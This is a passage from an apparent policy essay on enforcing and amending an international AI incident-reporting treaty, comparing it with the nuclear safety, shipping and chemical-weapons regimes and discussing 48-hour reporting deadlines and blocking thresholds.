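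The agency's response should therefore depend on which state fails to take part or report. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. If one of them skips a meeting, money, advice or a video link would probably help more than a penalty. If a state with frontier developers misses the 48-hour deadline, the agency could publish a notice that an incident remains unreported and question the company directly.

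Only states and regional organisations can join the Convention, but companies have signed the Paris Call themselves. An AI developer could similarly promise to answer the agency's questions even if its government never joined. The promise would be hard to enforce, but other countries could make it a condition of doing business in their markets. A government that wanted to protect its companies could still forbid them to answer.

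Tougher measures depend on powerful countries. Wasil describes how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, while stricter enforcement failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. Brundage draws a similar conclusion from Iran, which was bombed even though inspectors had established most of the facts. An AI agency would have even less leverage over a permanent member of the Security Council that did not join.

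Penalties can also discourage honest reporting. A developer that expects to lose its market for admitting a break-in may decide that the customer caused it and that nothing serious happened. A better rule would punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and leave compensation for the bank to the courts or to a liability scheme like those for nuclear accidents.

### How to amend the treaty

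The Convention on Nuclear Safety is very hard to amend, as Switzerland found after Fukushima. An AI treaty with the same procedure would probably be out of date before its first amendment took effect. The shipping convention is a faster model, because changes to its dangerous-goods rules take effect unless enough governments object.

Suppose the AI treaty had 60 parties. Under the Convention's rule, three-quarters of them, or 45, would have to ratify a change, so 16 governments could block it by doing nothing. Under the shipping rule, more than a third, or at least 21, would have to object to block a change, so slow governments would no longer hold up the rest.

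In shipping, countries that together have half the world's merchant tonnage can also block a change. A similar clause based on computing power would probably give the United States a veto by itself. That would be a serious drawback, but the United States might not join without some protection of this kind, and its absence would do more damage than an occasional veto.

The faster procedure should cover only an annex with the reporting deadline and a few other details. The duty to report would stay in the main text, which governments could change only by ratifying an amendment. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could happen within hours or even minutes. If experience showed that 48 hours was too long, the parties could shorten the deadline to six hours without sending a new treaty to every parliament.

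Some legislatures would still object to having their silence treated as consent. The treaty could let a government reject a particular change by notifying the agency, as states can with international aviation standards. This would create the two tiers of duties that Grossi warned about in 2015, but the difference between them would be limited. For example, a country that rejected the six-hour deadline would still have to report the break-in within 48 hours.
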